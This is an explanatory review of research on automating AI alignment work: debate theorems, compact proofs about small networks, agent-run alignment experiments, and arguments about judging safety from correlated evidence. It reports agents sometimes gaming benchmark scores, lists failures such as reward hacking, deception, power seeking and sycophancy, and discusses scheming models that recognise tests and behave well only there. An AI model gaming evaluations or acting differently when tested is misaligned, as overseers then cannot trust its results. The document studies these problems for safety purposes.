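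Lean's kernel has checked the main result. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the Lean version covers the correctness of the verdict and the number of questions put to human judgment, but not memory or any other computing time. It also defines K's role slightly differently, which makes its theorem a little stronger than the paper's. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

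Later work has tried to relax the premises. A dishonest system can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent exponentially long to find. The 2023 theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that a person could check the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a new form of debate to address the problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that proves its answer to the judge.

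### Bounds on a small network's performance

The debate theorem is about a procedure that any pair of systems could follow, whereas Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved results about particular trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This quickly becomes impossible for larger networks and longer inputs, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs.

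They first worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives much more weight to larger numbers in the list and copies the number with the most weight. This let them prove that a network's answers on simple lists determine many of its answers on complicated ones. Take the list 5, 9, 40, 12. Roughly speaking, if the network is right on every list made up of 40, 12 and only one of the other two numbers, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12, it must also be right on the original. The program then has far fewer cases to check.

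| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | 2 million | 70.2% |

The savings grow with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, running every case would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The proof based on simple lists guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

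Each guarantee consists of a theorem that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and a record of running that program on one network. Gross and colleagues proved the theorem on paper, not in a proof assistant. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the program used floating point, and they left closing that gap to future work.

The guarantees get weaker as the proofs get shorter because the bound must allow for the worst case in everything the proof leaves out. Small unexplained effects inside a network usually cancel out, but unless this is proved, the bound has to add them up. With many layers, the bound can become too loose to be useful. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own. After ten layers the proven bound is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, however small the true error is.

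*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports this problem in a small language model that writes children's stories. Earlier proofs of this kind had to be written by hand for each network. The paper outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal signals into recognisable features. The method gives informative bounds for single layers, but the error terms for the whole model are so large that the guarantee is worthless.

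In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) obtained what they believe are the first formal guarantees about tools for interpreting large language models. Researchers often study a simplified stand-in for part of a model because its features are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff show why this can mislead a safety auditor. In one example, replacing a word in a request with a synonym changes the topic indicated by the stand-in's main features from cultivating a pathogen to workplace culture.

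The method proves that, for a whole region of inputs around a sentence, the stand-in's output differs from the original's by at most δ. Training the stand-in with this test in mind reduced the provable δ by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay among the most active when the wording changed. This may be partly because GPT-2 is sensitive to wording, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time. The verifier handles one layer at a time, and its developers plan to extend it to a whole model.

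Gross and colleagues' approach can in principle bound any aspect of a model's performance that has a formal specification. Picking the largest number is easy to specify, but doing what users intend is not, so better verifiers alone would not produce a proof that a model is aligned.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

A research task is outcome-gradable if a program can score the result numerically, even when nobody can prove that a method will work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with such a task. A small language model supervised the training of a larger one, as a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

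The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets it to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

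Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Over five days they worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97 of the gap. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and recovered 0.23. The difference is large, although the comparison favours the agents because the researchers were tuning four published methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents did better when each was told to begin with a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

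The score of 0.97 comes from the task the agents were trying to improve on, so transfer to other tasks is a better test. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, allowing only the settings to change. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

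Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they hadn't drawn out the model's preferences well enough, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to discover them.

### Ten alignment failures

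*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a task closer to everyday safety work. For each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero.

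The results that Chen and colleagues report vary widely:

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage | 41% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

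The other five lie between 39% and 79%. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool. These results are good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour and didn't just raise particular scores. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

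Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of it in the released version. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study.

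In both studies, agents sometimes gamed the score, though in the August study none of the confirmed attempts became a reported result.

The benchmarks have limits even when agents don't cheat. The August study rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but its tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. Anthropic adds that some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

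Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is relatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is fair for individual fixes, but people chose the benchmarks, and language models graded some of the answers and all of the Petri conversations. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become the design of evaluations that agents can optimise for without overfitting. Deciding what those evaluations should measure is a judgment that no benchmark score can settle.

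### Inferring safety from proxies

Bowkis and colleagues examine a later stage, when agents help decide whether a new model is safe to use. In the plan they consider, each generation of agents works with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimated probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. They argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the estimate could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

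Developers can't put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal signals. Someone then has to judge how much these reveal about behaviour in real use. This is less of a problem in capability research, because developers can usually measure directly whether a model has become better at a task.

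In most sciences, later results eventually expose bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then special relativity overturned the idea. The mistake did little harm. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the deployment of a dangerous AI model before anyone finds the mistake, and researchers may not have a chance to correct it.

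Human researchers also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval selects for errors that reviewers miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. As agents improve, their arguments may come to depend on concepts that people can't follow. The volume of their work could also push reviewers to hurry.

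### Ten studies and one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the safety of a new model but depend on the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

For example, suppose that each of ten studies has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. Each favourable result is then three times as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results favour safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

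Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and that there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model recognises the tests and behaves well in them, so each study comes out favourably with probability 0.9 whether the model is safe or not. The probability of ten favourable results is then:

- for a safe model, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- for an unsafe model, 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.0349 ≈ 0.0349

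The ten results now favour safety by only about 10 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe rises to 1 in 11. Lean could check every proof and calculation in the ten studies, and they could all be correct.

More studies of the same kind would hardly help, but better evidence about the assumption would:

| Evidence, all favourable | Odds in favour of safety |
|---|---|
| 10 independent studies | 59,000 to 1 |
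| 10 studies with a shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 10 to 1 |
| 100 studies with the same assumption | 10 to 1 |
| 10 studies with a shared assumption that has a 1% chance of being false | 100 to 1 |
| Two groups of 5 studies, each with its own assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 93 to 1 |

The last row holds only if the two assumptions fail independently. The result also depends on what happens when an assumption is false. If each study then had a 50% chance of a favourable result whether or not the AI was safe, ten favourable results would still favour safety by about 3,000 to 1. The worst case is an assumption whose failure makes every study come out favourable.

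Nobody can do this calculation for an unnoticed shared assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some to go unnoticed. Using agents built from the same model adds to this risk. The dependence can also be complicated, since papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent.

### Can anyone check the rest?

One reply is that evaluating research is easier than producing it. The April experiment supports this for work that can be graded by its outcome. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than devising them would have. But they expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow. Leike, a co-author of the experiment, made earlier proposals that helped inspire the plan Bowkis and colleagues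 examine.

The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study also found the flaws in two papers written by agents, but some flaws are not visible in any single paper. In the example of the ten studies, a referee could approve each paper in an afternoon without noticing what they have in common. Checking whether a model behaves differently in tests may be as hard as any of the original research.

Another reply is that agents could learn good judgment from tasks that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. But an agent trained this way learns how models behave in the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, its skill may not carry over to designing tests that do, and researchers who can't evaluate the new tests won't be able to tell whether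 it has.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, gives one condition under which this approach could be safe. Researchers would need to understand generalisation well enough to predict an agent's performance on tasks they can't check from its performance on tasks they can. Otherwise, they would have to get better at evaluating the hard tasks directly. The August study shows that training methods can generalise from some benchmarks to others, but every step of that generalisation was measurable, so it doesn't settle whether they generalise to tasks people can't check. Models' skill at writing doesn't settle this either, because most people can tell whether writing is good.

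Researchers could test generalisation on problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished too recently to be in an agent's training data, or tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for non-experts. An agent could train with feedback from non-experts, and experts could then grade the result. This would provide evidence about hard-to-supervise tasks in general, but not about tasks that even experts misjudge.

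Another option is to break a hard judgment into smaller ones, as debate does. Some of the pieces will still be fuzzy. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a different model. Decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Combining the pieces of an argument is harder when they are uncertain and correlated. In the 2023 debate theorem, each step follows from earlier ones, so a single bad step is enough to expose a false argument. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities, and the total can be wrong even when each probability is right. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by a self-described outsider to the field, points out a related difficulty in the 2025 form of debate,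 where one guarantee requires independent pieces of evidence for each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't verify this independence, and they list the problem as open.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers could diagram which pieces of evidence depend on one another, as engineers sometimes do when writing safety cases for other technologies. They also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then scoring the result by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from it. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer dependencies to trace. But the score would measure agreement with the original conclusions, so if those all rest on a false assumption, the new studies could repeat it.
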